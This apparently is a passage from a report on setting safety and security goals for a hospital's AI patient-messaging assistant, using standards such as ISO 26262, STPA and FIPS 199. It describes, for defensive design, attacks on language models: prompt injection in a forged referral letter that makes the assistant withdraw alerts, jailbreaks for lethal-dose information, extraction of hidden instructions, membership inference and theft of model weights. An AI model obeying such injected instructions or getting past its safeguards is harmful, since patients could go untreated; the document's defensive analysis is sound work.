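ISO 14971 is a sensible framework for any system that affects patients. In June 2026 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 24971-2, that applies the standard to machine learning. It includes a table of 15 kinds of problem, such as bias and overtrust, with possible ways to control each, but it excludes large language models and generative AI, so it doesn't cover systems like this one. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls this exclusion self-contradictory on a strict reading, because language models meet the specification's own definition of machine learning. NSF adds that the specification assumes a limited range of outputs and a right answer that someone can define.

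The assistant's sorting job fits that assumption, because a message either is an emergency or isn't, and a panel of doctors can decide which. Drafting replies does not fit, because there are countless acceptable replies and countless harmful ones. The supplier could use the specification's table for sorting and explain why in its risk file, but it would need other evidence for the replies. NSF warns that, even for sorting, the document names matters such as sample size and changes in the incoming data without saying how to measure them.

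ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, assigns a grade to each safety goal. For each hazard in a given driving situation, the manufacturer scores the severity of the injuries (S0 to S3), how often cars are in that situation (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avert the harm (C0 to C3). If no score is zero, a total of 10 means Automotive Safety Integrity Level D, the strictest grade, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. A complete loss of braking at speed would score S3, E4 and C3, and get a D.

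The controllability score could be useful to the hospital. A driver whose headlights go out notices at once and can slow down, but a patient who has received a confirmation for Tuesday doesn't know anything is wrong and can't act on it. The hospital could easily rate controllability too generously by assuming the nurse will step in, even though the many false alerts make that less likely.

The integrity level then determines how rigorously engineers must specify, build and test the system. For level D, the standard also sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. This rigorous process suits the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that puts an alert on the nurse's screen, but it is much less useful for the model itself. Khlaaf points out that software engineers gain confidence from techniques such as formal verification (a mathematical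 proof that a program meets its specification), and that nobody has yet developed equivalents for trained models. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. ISO 26262 also addresses only malfunctions, and the car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for cars that do harm when nothing has broken.

STPA mainly addresses harm of that kind. Analysts first list the losses, hazards and constraints. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and work out why a controller might give them. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas use the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its landing legs shook the touchdown sensors as they unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Every part worked as specified. Thomas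 (2024) reduces the accident to one unsafe command, switching off the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air.

Commands can be unsafe in four ways, and the hospital can go through them for each thing the assistant does:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| It is missing | No alert goes out for a message about chest pain |
| It should not have been given | Alerts go out for repeat prescriptions, and nurses start to skim |
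| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The patient gets a booking confirmation before a nurse has read the alert |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The assistant withdraws the alert when the patient writes that she feels a bit better |

Inverting each entry gives a constraint, such as "the assistant must not withdraw an alert that no nurse has read". Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when the hazard has already occurred. For the hospital, these would require someone to notice when an emergency message has waited ten minutes, and to reach the patient. The two advise against naming a solution at this stage, because a better one may turn up later.

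STPA suits hospital software well. In a September 2025 report listed by MIT, Thomas and three colleagues applied it to health information technology at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and found seven recurring weaknesses, including late or unused feedback and clinical rules that nobody owned. However, STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot supply the limit. Some of the handbook's example constraints have "TBD" where the number should be. The hospital would do best to find its hazards with STPA, then set limits and follow them up under ISO 14971.

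STPA also takes a lot of skilled labour, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies its cost, not its value, as the barrier to wider use. Having a language model write the analysis could reduce this work, but Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed, and another in which only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios that four models wrote for a related method were valid. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents a tool that uses a language model for STPA, then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with unresolved errors.

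### Why trained models don't fail like machine parts

Many safety methods began with hardware. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, engineers go through a machine part by part and work out how each could fail and what would follow. Makers can test thousands of identical bearings, measure how often they wear out, and combine such rates into a failure rate for the whole machine. Khlaaf argues that this does not carry over to software, whose failures are systematic. A programming mistake produces the same failure every time the same conditions occur, until someone changes the design.

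This problem is worse in trained models, because nobody wrote the mistake and nobody can find it by reading the code. Suppose 40 of the day's 50 emergency messages are in fluent English and the assistant recognises 99.5 per cent of them. If it recognises 92 per cent of the other 10, the overall figure is still 98 per cent, but an emergency message in broken English is 16 times as likely to be missed as a fluent one. If a new clinic opens and the mix changes to 30 fluent messages and 20 others, the misses rise from 1 to 1.75 a day although the model has not changed. Replacing a worn bearing with an identical new one solves the problem, but an identical copy of the model would miss the same messages.

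The 98 per cent is still worth measuring, as long as everyone remembers that it describes one mix of patients at one time. Part-by-part methods also confuse reliability with safety, which slides from INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, clearly distinguish. An assistant that crashes twice a week and tells patients to ring the hospital is unreliable, though perhaps not unsafe. Another that reliably files every message within a second is still dangerous if it puts a few in the wrong queue.

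### Stating the operating conditions

Since a model's failure rate depends on what it receives, a safety goal should say what it is supposed to receive. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving, which is a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Her version for AI has five categories, and the hospital might fill them in as follows (all the entries are illustrative):

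| Category | Stated condition | Outside the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Messages from registered adult outpatients | A parent writing about a baby |
| Users | A nurse is watching the alert screen | A night shift with nobody at the screen |
| Vector (how data reach the model) | Typed text | Photographs and voice messages |
| Protected characteristics | Languages in which the assistant has passed the emergency test | Every other language |
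| Assets | The patient records are up to date and available | The records system is down |

Khlaaf has assessors consider combinations of the categories and ask what could go wrong in each. One of her entries combines human health, training data and race. It describes a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent all skin tones, so it may call a cancer benign on darker skin. She grades this 2B, critical and probable. An assessor who looked only at average accuracy would probably not have written this entry.

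The stated range also determines when a nurse takes over from the assistant, because a nurse reads any message that falls outside it. If 5 per cent of messages do, nurses have 500 a day to read on top of the alerts, which gives the hospital a strong incentive to state the range too broadly. Some messages outside the range are also hard to detect, since software can recognise Portuguese more easily than an unfamiliar illness.

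Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, describe a medical monitoring agent that meets a rare but harmless heart rhythm. It has no category for "unknown", so it classifies the rhythm as cardiac arrest and gives the patient an electric shock. They propose setting, before deployment, the thresholds at which an agent must reconsider or hand over to a person. In their simulation, almost no failures went unnoticed, compared with 96 per cent for a system that relied on its sensors alone. This evidence is thin because they wrote the simulation themselves. Their index for handing over also depends on how the user reacts to the agent, for example by answering slowly or refusing, so it would detect a frustrated patient more readily than an unfamiliar heart rhythm. Writing the handover rule in advance is still a sound idea.

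### A model with no fixed use

The hospital can state operating conditions because it knows what its assistant is for, but the model's developer sells it to hospitals, law firms and games studios. Khlaaf considers it intractable to assess such a model for every possible use, and would assess each intended use separately. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

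Siddique uses the example of a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly to show that a hazard's severity depends on the setting. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, where patients can't move away quickly, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not respond to a warning. Likewise, a sentence giving a wrong dose is harmless in a crime novel but could kill if it appeared in a reply to a patient.

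Developers still have to set some goals before they know their customers, and benchmarks offer a ready-made list of harms. *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers general-purpose chatbots and sorts dangerous content into 12 categories, grouped into physical hazards, nonphysical hazards (psychological, social or economic damage) and hazards that depend on context. Testers send the chatbot prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers and assess the responses, so buyers can compare models on the same terms. But its hazards are types of text, so a model could do very well on *AILuminate* and still miss every heart attack. A patient who reports chest pain isn't trying to draw out a dangerous answer, and the reply "your appointment is on Tuesday" contains no dangerous content.

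Another benchmark, AgentHarm, tests actions as well as words. It has 208 scenarios in eight categories of harm, each with a harmful purpose hidden in a task that requires the model to use tools. This is closer to what the assistant does when it books and alerts, but the scenarios again involve people who want something harmful, and most of the hospital's patients don't.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to write goals that do not depend on the application. Safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. These are well-formed constraints for a developer who cannot foresee every use, but they are very hard to check, because someone has to measure what the model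 can do and compare it with what the safeguards can handle.

It is therefore reasonable for the developer to set goals for harms that would be severe in any setting, and to publish the conditions under which it has tested the model. Each customer then writes the goals for its own use. Before signing the contract, the customer should find out how much of the evidence it will have to produce itself.

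### Goals that only look finished

"The assistant shall send every emergency message to a nurse" describes what the assistant is for. As with Khlaaf's automated car and its lanes, the assistant could meet this requirement while patients died waiting among the false alerts. A quick test for any proposed goal is to ask whether the system could meet it and still cause the harm the goal is meant to prevent.

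The goal "The assistant shall minimise the risk of delayed treatment" mentions a harm but sets no limit on the risk. After a death, the supplier could say it had met this goal, the family could disagree, and no record would settle the dispute. Goals that rely on words such as "appropriate" or "unsafe" have the same problem, which is partly why Leveson and Thomas keep "unsafe" out of their hazard statements.

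"The assistant shall refuse 99 per cent of harmful requests" measures refusals rather than harm, although it has a limit and anyone can check it. Almohammadi and colleagues applied their handover rule to recorded AgentHarm runs from seven models. For one model the share of harmful tasks refused rose from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent, and for five the rule made no difference. These figures measure how often a model declined, but not how badly the tasks that got through would have hurt anyone. Refusals also turn away people with legitimate questions, which is a separate drawback.

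In the hospital, a refusal can itself be a hazard. Suppose a woman writes to ask how many painkillers would be fatal. A refusal counts as a success under this goal, but she may already have taken an overdose, and no nurse will read her message if the assistant declines and marks it closed. The hospital needs one goal that limits how often the assistant gives out information about lethal doses, and another that limits how long any message suggesting an overdose can wait for a nurse.

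## Writing security goals

Each of the hospital's safety goals names a harm and sets a limit. A security goal names an asset, the property it must keep, and the attacker who might compromise that property. "The assistant shall resist hackers" names no asset or property, so after an incident the supplier and the hospital could dispute whether the supplier had met it. "Nobody with an ordinary patient account can read another patient's record" is better because a tester with such an account can check it by trying.

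ISO/SAE 21434 gives carmakers a procedure for writing security goals. It covers attacks on cars much as ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) works through the standard's headlamp example, from when the standard was still a proposal. Engineers draw the lamp's system and its boundary, then list the assets, such as the wiring that carries messages between the car's computers. For each asset, they ask what would happen if it lost a security property such as integrity or availability. If the messages lose their integrity, the lamp may go out during a night drive. If the wiring becomes unavailable, the driver may be unable to switch the lamp on.

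After that, the engineers work out how somebody could cause the damage, for instance by forging a message or flooding the wiring with junk. They rate the damage, trace the routes an attacker could take, judge how easy each route is, and combine damage and ease into a risk value. The likely entry points in this example (the car's Bluetooth and mobile connections and its diagnostic socket) all lie outside the headlamp's boundary. The hospital's assistant has a similar weakness, because its referral letters come from surgeries the hospital does not run.

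### What there is to protect

Any hospital would list patient records, the calendar and the alert screen as assets. The language model brings at least six more.

| Asset | If an outsider reads it | If an outsider changes it | If it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Strangers learn what patients' letters said | The model learns to misfile certain messages | The developer cannot investigate a fault |
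| Model weights | A thief runs the model without restrictions | The model carries a hidden trigger | The assistant stops |
| Hidden instructions (the system prompt) | An attacker learns how the assistant sorts messages | Chest pain goes into the routine queue | The model no longer knows what counts as an emergency |
| Conversation logs | Strangers read what patients confided | The hospital cannot prove what a patient wrote | Nobody can trace a missed emergency |
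| Tool permissions | An attacker learns which systems the assistant can reach | The assistant gains the power to edit doses | It cannot book or send alerts |
| Safeguards | An attacker studies a filter to find what gets past it | Dangerous answers get out | Dangerous answers get out, or all replies stop |

An attacker can learn about training data without seeing it. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) describes membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attack exploits small differences between a model's responses to records it was trained on and its responses to others. If the hospital had trained the model on letters from its HIV clinic, learning that a person's letter was among them would be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

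Many operators keep the hidden instructions secret, partly because good ones take a lot of work to write. According to Qi and colleagues, the instructions may also contain private examples, and attackers have already extracted such instructions from many customised versions of ChatGPT. The hospital would do well to assume that patients will read its instructions, and to keep names and passwords out of them.

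Some people can read the hospital's logs without attacking the system. Qi and colleagues point out that the company providing an AI service can itself be the adversary, since it can read everything on its servers. A security goal that protects the logs only from outsiders would not cover the developer's staff.

Tool permissions are the easiest of the six to protect. The assistant needs to read records but not change them. If the software firm gives it read-only access, an attacker who takes over the model completely still cannot alter a dose.

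The weights belong to the developer, and RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explains why thieves want them. Rebuilding a leading model takes data, methods and a great deal of computing, reportedly $78 million worth for GPT-4. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's general design and enough computing to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The developer can't monitor the stolen copy or take it back. If the developer has published the weights, there is no longer any reason to guard particular copies, so the table doesn't need this row.

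Developers' assets also include the ideas behind their models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes these ideas as harder to isolate than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some could leak in a short conversation or from a glance at a screen. A hospital has no such secrets of its own, though someone it hires might know some.

### Attacks outside the three properties

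Confidentiality, integrity and availability do not cover everything an attacker might want. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, sort attacks on generative AI by four goals:

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable access to the system.
- In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants.
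- In a privacy compromise, the attacker gets at restricted information, which may be personal data or details of the model itself. Cybersecurity specialists would usually call this a loss of confidentiality.
- In misuse, the attacker gets round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Vassilev gives this definition in slides on the taxonomy.

The taxonomy also has a heading for attacks through suppliers, which describes the route of an attack rather than its purpose. It has no misuse category for predictive AI, such as a program that sorts scans into healthy and diseased, presumably because such a program holds no dangerous knowledge that someone could extract.

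Prompt injection threatens all four goals, since an attacker can use it to jam the assistant, make it misfile a message, extract a record or get a forbidden answer. "The assistant shall withstand prompt injection" is therefore a poor security goal, because it names a technique but not what the hospital wants to protect.

Misuse does not fit neatly under confidentiality, integrity or availability. A patient who jailbreaks the assistant to learn a lethal dose has read nobody's record, changed neither the weights nor the records, and left the service running normally for everyone else. Qi and colleagues treat this as an integrity violation, because they count the safeguards as part of the system and the attacker has impaired how it works. A separate heading for misuse seems more useful in practice, because the attacker is a legitimate user, and a team that thinks of attackers as people without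 an account will overlook him.

In 1998 the security researcher Donn Parker proposed adding possession, authenticity and utility to confidentiality, integrity and availability. He illustrated possession with a thief who steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN. While the envelope stays sealed, the thief has learned nothing, but the owner has lost control of it and has good reason to worry. A developer would be in the same position if someone stole an encrypted copy of its model's weights.

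Authenticity matters more to the hospital. A referral letter can reach the assistant unaltered and still be a forgery. American law deals with this by including authenticity in its definition of integrity. Parker's utility covers cases such as encrypted records whose key is lost. Those records are already unavailable by the definition used here, so utility adds little. The hospital doesn't need Parker's full list, but it should ask how anyone would know who sent each document the assistant reads.

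### Breaches that hurt nobody

A patient who gets the assistant to write an obscene poem about the parking charges has broken a safeguard but harmed nobody. Qi and colleagues argue that such harmless jailbreaks still matter, for two reasons. First, researchers can study how people attack and defend a safeguard separately from the damage that follows. Security specialists routinely work this way, much as a locksmith can test a lock without knowing what the room will hold. Second, as models become more powerful, a given safeguard will hold back greater harm, and people who have practised while little was at stake will be better prepared.

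The objection is that this method counts breaches that hurt nobody. *When it comes to AI incidents*, the post on the OECD's site, assumes that all security incidents are harm events. On that view, the poem is not an incident unless the breach itself counts as a harm. In practice, somebody may also overlook one silenced alert if the hospital's security log holds 400 rude poems (an illustrative number) as well.

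A harmless breach matters more if the same trick could cause a harmful one. If a single filter blocks both obscene poems and lethal doses, the trick that produced the poem may well produce the dose, and the hospital has a warning before anyone is hurt. If the poem only broke a style rule in the hidden instructions, and a separate program checks every outgoing reply for doses, the poem reveals very little about whether a lethal dose would get through. The hospital can test this by trying the same trick on the dose question.

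Qi and colleagues argue more convincingly that such breaches should be recorded, but their critics are right that the number of breaches is a poor measure of danger. Qi and colleagues accept that the jailbroken models of 2024 caused moderate harm. The hospital can log the poem as a breach, then rate the impact of whatever else the same trick makes possible.

### Rating the impact

American federal agencies rate impact with NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), better known as FIPS 199. Private operators of critical infrastructure may use it too. It has three grades:

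| Grade | Effect on the organisation | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It performs its main functions noticeably less well | Minor harm |
| Moderate | It performs its main functions much less well | Significant harm, short of death or life-threatening injury |
| High | It cannot perform one or more of its main functions | Severe harm, including death or life-threatening injury |

An agency grades each type of information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. It may mark confidentiality "not applicable", as for a public web page, but it must always grade the other two. For each property, the system as a whole takes the highest grade of any information it holds.

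NIST gives the example of a power plant that supplies a military base. Its control system holds sensor readings and routine paperwork. The readings don't need to be secret, but false or missing readings would be disastrous, so they are rated "not applicable" for confidentiality and "high" for integrity and availability. The paperwork is rated "low" for all three. The system gets the higher rating for each property, which makes it low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a breach could reveal information about the control system itself.

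The hospital might begin like this:

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | High: a violent former partner could learn an address | High: an altered dose could kill | Moderate: staff work from older notes and the phone |
| Hidden instructions | Low: an outsider learns the sorting rules | High: a changed rule could misfile chest pain | Moderate: staff sort messages by hand |
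| Emergency alerts | Moderate: a stranger sees a name and a symptom | High: someone could withdraw a real alert | Moderate: nurses read the queue themselves |

The low grade for the hidden instructions is defensible only if knowing them doesn't help anyone reach the records. NIST wants information about the system, such as a password file, to have protection that matches the most sensitive data the system handles.

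The moderate grades for availability in the last two rows are mistakes. They assume the hospital could cope with a failure, without counting the hours nurses would need to read the messages themselves. At half a minute each, 10,000 messages take 83 hours to read, so more than ten nurses would have to do nothing else for a full eight-hour shift every day. Emergencies arrive at about two an hour, so if the alerts failed for eight hours, about 17 emergency messages would sit in the queue among more than 3,000 others, and a patient with a heart attack could die waiting. That is a high impact under NIST's definition. The availability grade for the hidden instructions should also be high, because the assistant can't recognise an emergency without them.

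FIPS 199 has always included harm to individuals, but NIST introduces the grades as measures of the potential impact "on an organization". A hospital IT department that stopped reading there would grade an outage only by its effect on the hospital's work. ISO/SAE 21434 makes that mistake harder. As Dantas and colleagues describe it, engineers rate each kind of damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible, separately for its effect on safety, finances, operation and privacy. The safety rating has to follow from ISO 26262, so the security team can't set its own criteria for injuries.

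| Damage | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlamp goes out during a night drive | Major | Negligible | Major | Negligible |
| Driver cannot switch the headlamp on | Moderate | Negligible | Major | Negligible |
| Hospital's alerts stop for eight hours (illustrative) | Severe | Moderate | Moderate | Negligible |

The headlamp rows come from Dantas and colleagues. They differ only in their safety rating, perhaps because a driver whose lamp won't come on can decide not to set off. The hospital's operational rating is still "moderate", but it can no longer hide the safety rating, which is now listed beside it.

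Under the highest-value rule of FIPS 199, the hospital's system comes out as high for all three properties once the availability grades are right, so the grades no longer show where to spend money first. The rule would also require the same protection for the appointment calendar as for the alerts, since they share a system. The hospital could avoid this by moving the alerts to a small separate system with its own connection to the nurses' screen. That would also stop someone who broke into the calendar from silencing the alerts from there.

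### Naming the attacker

These ratings measure damage but not its likelihood. The hospital can estimate the likelihood of accidents by counting them. Suppose a certain odd phrase makes the assistant withdraw whatever alert is waiting on the nurse's screen, and one message in 10,000 happens to contain it. This would happen by accident about once a day, but an attacker who knows the phrase can reliably cause it whenever he chooses.

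The tests described for the safety goals would probably not reveal the fault. A run of 4,500 test messages drawn from the same sort of text would have about a 64 per cent chance of not containing the phrase. Qi and colleagues conclude that past frequencies are a poor guide to attacks, because attackers keep changing their methods and look for the weakest point. A security goal therefore has to specify which attackers the system is meant to withstand, instead of the rate that a safety goal would specify.

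Tallam classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know everything about the model, including its weights, grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, and black-box attackers can only send inputs and see the outputs. A patient is a black-box attacker, and a former employee of the software firm who kept a copy of the hidden instructions is a grey-box one. A defence that holds against one kind may fail against another. Black-box attackers can also practise on a similar model and then use what works on the real target. If the developer sells the same model to the public, an attacker can practise on it for weeks before writing to the hospital.

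RAND defines five security levels for model weights. Each level is the protection a developer needs against one of five classes of attacker, and each class has all the abilities of the class below it. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to breaking into the building. The experts then judged how feasible each method was for each class. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protecting against amateurs, level 3 against crime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the company its priority target.

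RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company, so they understate the risk of theft for a company that many attackers target. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeded would be 88 per cent. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed much more about the two strongest classes. RAND thinks the assessments may be too low, partly because the most capable attackers often go unnoticed for years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first set of requirements for Level 5, describes that level only as protection that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest states.

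A hospital could usefully ask its developer which of RAND's levels the developer meets. But the levels cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They do not measure whether an insider could alter the model or an attacker could take the service down, and those risks matter more to patients.

The hospital can still borrow the idea of choosing which attackers to defend against and not planning for stronger ones. It cannot realistically keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. It can reasonably plan for curious patients, people looking for a particular patient, criminals who want a ransom, and dishonest staff at the hospital or its suppliers. It should record that it has not planned for attacks by states, so that whoever signs off the system knows they are accepting that risk.

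### The hospital's security goals

With assets, impacts and attackers settled, the goals are fairly short. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Goal | Asset and property | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody with a patient account can make the assistant reveal another patient's record, even if they know its hidden instructions | Records, confidentiality | Someone looking for a particular patient |
| No text in a letter or message can withdraw or delay another patient's alert | Alerts, integrity | Anyone who can write to the hospital |
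| Emergency messages still reach a nurse within ten minutes while someone sends 100,000 junk messages in an hour | Alerts, availability | Criminals who want a ransom |
| No single employee of the software firm can change the hidden instructions without approval from the hospital | Hidden instructions, integrity | A dishonest or bribed employee |
| A user who spends a full day trying cannot get the assistant to explain a lethal dose | Safeguard against dangerous advice, integrity | A determined user |

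The second goal covers only "another patient's alert" because no system can stop people from hiding their own emergencies. The third uses the ten-minute limit from the safety goal for unread emergencies, but applies it during an attack. If the two teams had chosen their limits separately, the security team might have accepted four hours to restore the service, which is a common target for office software but far too slow for a patient having a heart attack.

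Each security goal defines a tester's role and what the tester may know and do. The goal is not met if the tester succeeds even once. Qi and colleagues note that security researchers largely discount a defence once a single attack designed for it succeeds, however many others it has stopped. A safeguard that fails this way may still be worth keeping, since it can prevent accidents among people who are not trying to break it.

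A pass is harder to interpret. Vassilev and colleagues explain that widely used machine-learning methods lack the security proofs that some cryptography has, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. When a tester fails to get the lethal dose in a day, the hospital learns only that this person did not succeed with these techniques. It should record each result with the date, the tester's knowledge and the time spent, and repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model or somebody publishes a new technique.

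## Comparing the two lists

The hospital now has a list of safety goals and a list of security goals, possibly written by different teams. Someone has to pair each safety goal with each security goal and work out how meeting one affects the other. Engineers of industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, pipelines and factories, sort the answers into four relations. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), which compares ways of analysing safety and security together, takes these relations from *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015).

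The standard example is a fire exit door. Locking it keeps burglars out but also stops people from getting out in a fire. Kolb and colleagues use the door to illustrate antagonism. The other three door entries below extend the example.

| Relation | Meaning | Fire exit | Hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | One goal can only hold if the other does | The door opens in a fire only if nobody has tampered with the smoke detector | Emergency messages reach a nurse in ten minutes only if no outsider can withdraw the alerts |
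| Mutual reinforcement | Measures for one goal also help the other | A bell on the door warns guards of intruders and tells fire wardens that someone has left | The assistant can read records but not change them, so neither an attacker nor the model's own mistake can alter a dose |
| Antagonism | Measures for one goal work against the other | Fire safety needs the door unlocked, and burglary protection needs it locked | An account locks after five wrong passwords, and a patient with chest pain can't send her message |
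| Independence | Neither goal affects the other | The width of the door has no bearing on who holds a key | Limiting answers about lethal doses has no bearing on whether patients can read each other's records |

Conditional dependence can run in either direction. The confidentiality of the records also depends on avoiding ordinary malfunctions, such as the assistant confusing two patients with the same name.

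Independence is the hardest relation to establish. Kolb and colleagues count two events as independent only if the chance of both happening equals the product of their separate chances and neither reinforces the other. The hospital's example in the last row would fail this test if one program checked every outgoing reply for both lethal doses and strangers' names, because a crash of that program would remove both protections. Before writing "independent", it is safer to find out which parts of the system the two goals share.

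### Finding the conflicts

If each list has only a handful of goals, a person can check every pair in an afternoon. But a car could easily have 200 safety requirements and 300 security requirements, which make 60,000 pairs and would take 1,000 hours to check at a minute each. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, reduce the work by first picking out the pairs that mention the same signal or function. They then check only those pairs, to see whether the two requirements could ever need that signal or function in opposite states.

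They show this with an emergency door that has a fire detector and an authentication device, such as a card reader:

- If there is a fire, the door is unlocked (SigFire ⇒ ¬DoorLock).
- If nobody has authenticated, the door is locked (¬Auth ⇒ DoorLock).

Both rules mention DoorLock, so the pair is a candidate. A logic solver then searches for a situation in which the door would have to be locked and unlocked at once. It finds one, a fire during which nobody has authenticated. Kolb and colleagues reached a similar result with Event-B, a mathematical language for specifying systems. Their model of the door was consistent only if a fire and a burglary never happened at the same time, an assumption they call unrealistic.

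Nigam and colleagues remove the contradiction by changing the security rule so that the door locks when nobody has authenticated and there is no fire. The rules now agree, but anyone who can set off the fire alarm can open the door. Kolb and colleagues mention this as a known way to get in. The smoke detector is therefore now an asset, and the security list needs a new goal to protect it.

The hospital's locked account has the same structure. The safety requirement is that the hospital accepts any message that describes an emergency, and the security requirement is that it accepts messages only from people who have logged in. Both concern accepting messages, and they clash when a patient with chest pain has forgotten her password. The hospital could let anyone write to a nurse without logging in, provided that the reply reveals nothing from the records. That would settle this conflict but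 make it easier to send 100,000 junk messages, so the goal about floods of junk becomes harder to meet. (Choosing between such repairs is a matter for the record of decisions, discussed later.)

The search works only if both teams use the same names. If one team writes "message accepted" and the other writes "session opened", they will not find the conflict. They will also miss conflicts over something that neither requirement mentions, such as the nurses' time. Suppose nurses have to confirm their identity each time they open an alert, to keep records confidential, and this takes 20 seconds. With 248 alerts a day, the nurses lose about 83 minutes, and they respond to every emergency 20 seconds later.

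Nigam and colleagues describe a second way to find conflicts, which doesn't depend on names. An airbag can fail by inflating when it shouldn't or by not inflating in a crash. If engineers add a check to stop an attacker from triggering it, they should then ask whether the check could also stop it from inflating in a crash. The hospital has the same problem if it filters out hoax emergencies. A filter strict enough to catch a prankster may also discard a message from a real patient who writes oddly because she is having a stroke.

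Some conflicts arise only after something has gone wrong. In *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022), two teams investigate a server that has gone down. The safety team finds a faulty configuration and wants to repair it over a remote connection. The security team finds a weakness in the software that provides the connection and disables that software, so the repair has to wait until someone reaches the machine in person. The paper presents this as what happened in Facebook's 2021 outage, but Facebook said that a faulty maintenance command had cut its network and that the strict security of its buildings and equipment then slowed the engineers who went there to fix it. On either account, security measures delayed the repair, and a comparison limited to normal operation would have missed this conflict. The hospital should therefore compare its two emergency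 plans as well as its goals.

### Goals that support each other

Comparing the two lists can also save money by showing where one measure serves both goals. Nigam and colleagues use the example of messages between parts of a machine. A safety engineer adds a checksum, and a security engineer adds a code with a secret key, like the one Alice needed against Eve. Since the keyed code also detects accidental corruption, the maker can drop the checksum. The hospital's software firm could do this for alerts sent to the nurses' screen.

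Using one mechanism for both safety and security has a drawback. If the key expires and nobody renews it, the screen will reject every alert as a forgery. The safety team therefore needs a say in how the firm manages its keys, which it would normally ignore.

Reinforcement can be one-way, and Kolb and colleagues suggest defining that kind first. Read-only access to the records helps both lists equally, but an alarm that goes off when the nurses' screen shows no alerts is closer to one-way. The screen shows about ten alerts an hour on average, so an hour with none at a busy time almost certainly means something is wrong. The safety team would install the alarm to catch crashes, but it would also reveal an attacker who had silenced every alert. It would miss an attacker who withdrew a single patient's alert, so the security team still needs its own protection against that.

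The two analyses can also help each other. Safety engineers already know which single failures would be disastrous, and Nigam and colleagues point out that security testers can use this knowledge to decide where to attack first. If the hospital's safety analysis shows that every alert passes through one server, a tester with a week should spend most of it on that server. The tester can also use the four ways a command can be unsafe, by trying to make the assistant withhold an alert, send a false one, delay one or withdraw one.

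The record should include pairs of goals that support each other, because somebody may later remove a measure that serves both. Suppose the software firm wants to let the assistant update patient records, to save the nurses typing. The security team might agree after adding a password and a log. If nobody has written down that read-only access also protects patients from the model's mistakes, the safety team may never hear of the change.

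### From a security failure to an injury

A ransom demand at the hospital could lead to a death. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction in a forged referral letter, and the assistant obeys it and withdraws every alert on the nurses' screen. Emergencies arrive at about two an hour, so after three hours six patients are waiting for nurses who don't know about them. Five give up and call an ambulance. The sixth, who has been told that someone will be in touch, dies of a heart attack at home.

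The security team would record a three-hour breach of the alerts' integrity, and the safety team would record a death after delayed treatment, possibly weeks later. If nobody compares the records, the security team will rate the breach by the hours of lost service, and the safety team will look for a fault in the model.

The forged message in Dantas and colleagues' headlamp example could cause an accident in the same way. Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues (2018) describe a real case in *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*. A former employee with a grudge hacked a water treatment facility in Queensland, Australia, and released nearly a million litres of raw sewage into waterways and parks. Hänninen and colleagues write that most safety standards would not have required anyone to consider an attacker like him.

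### From a malfunction to a break-in

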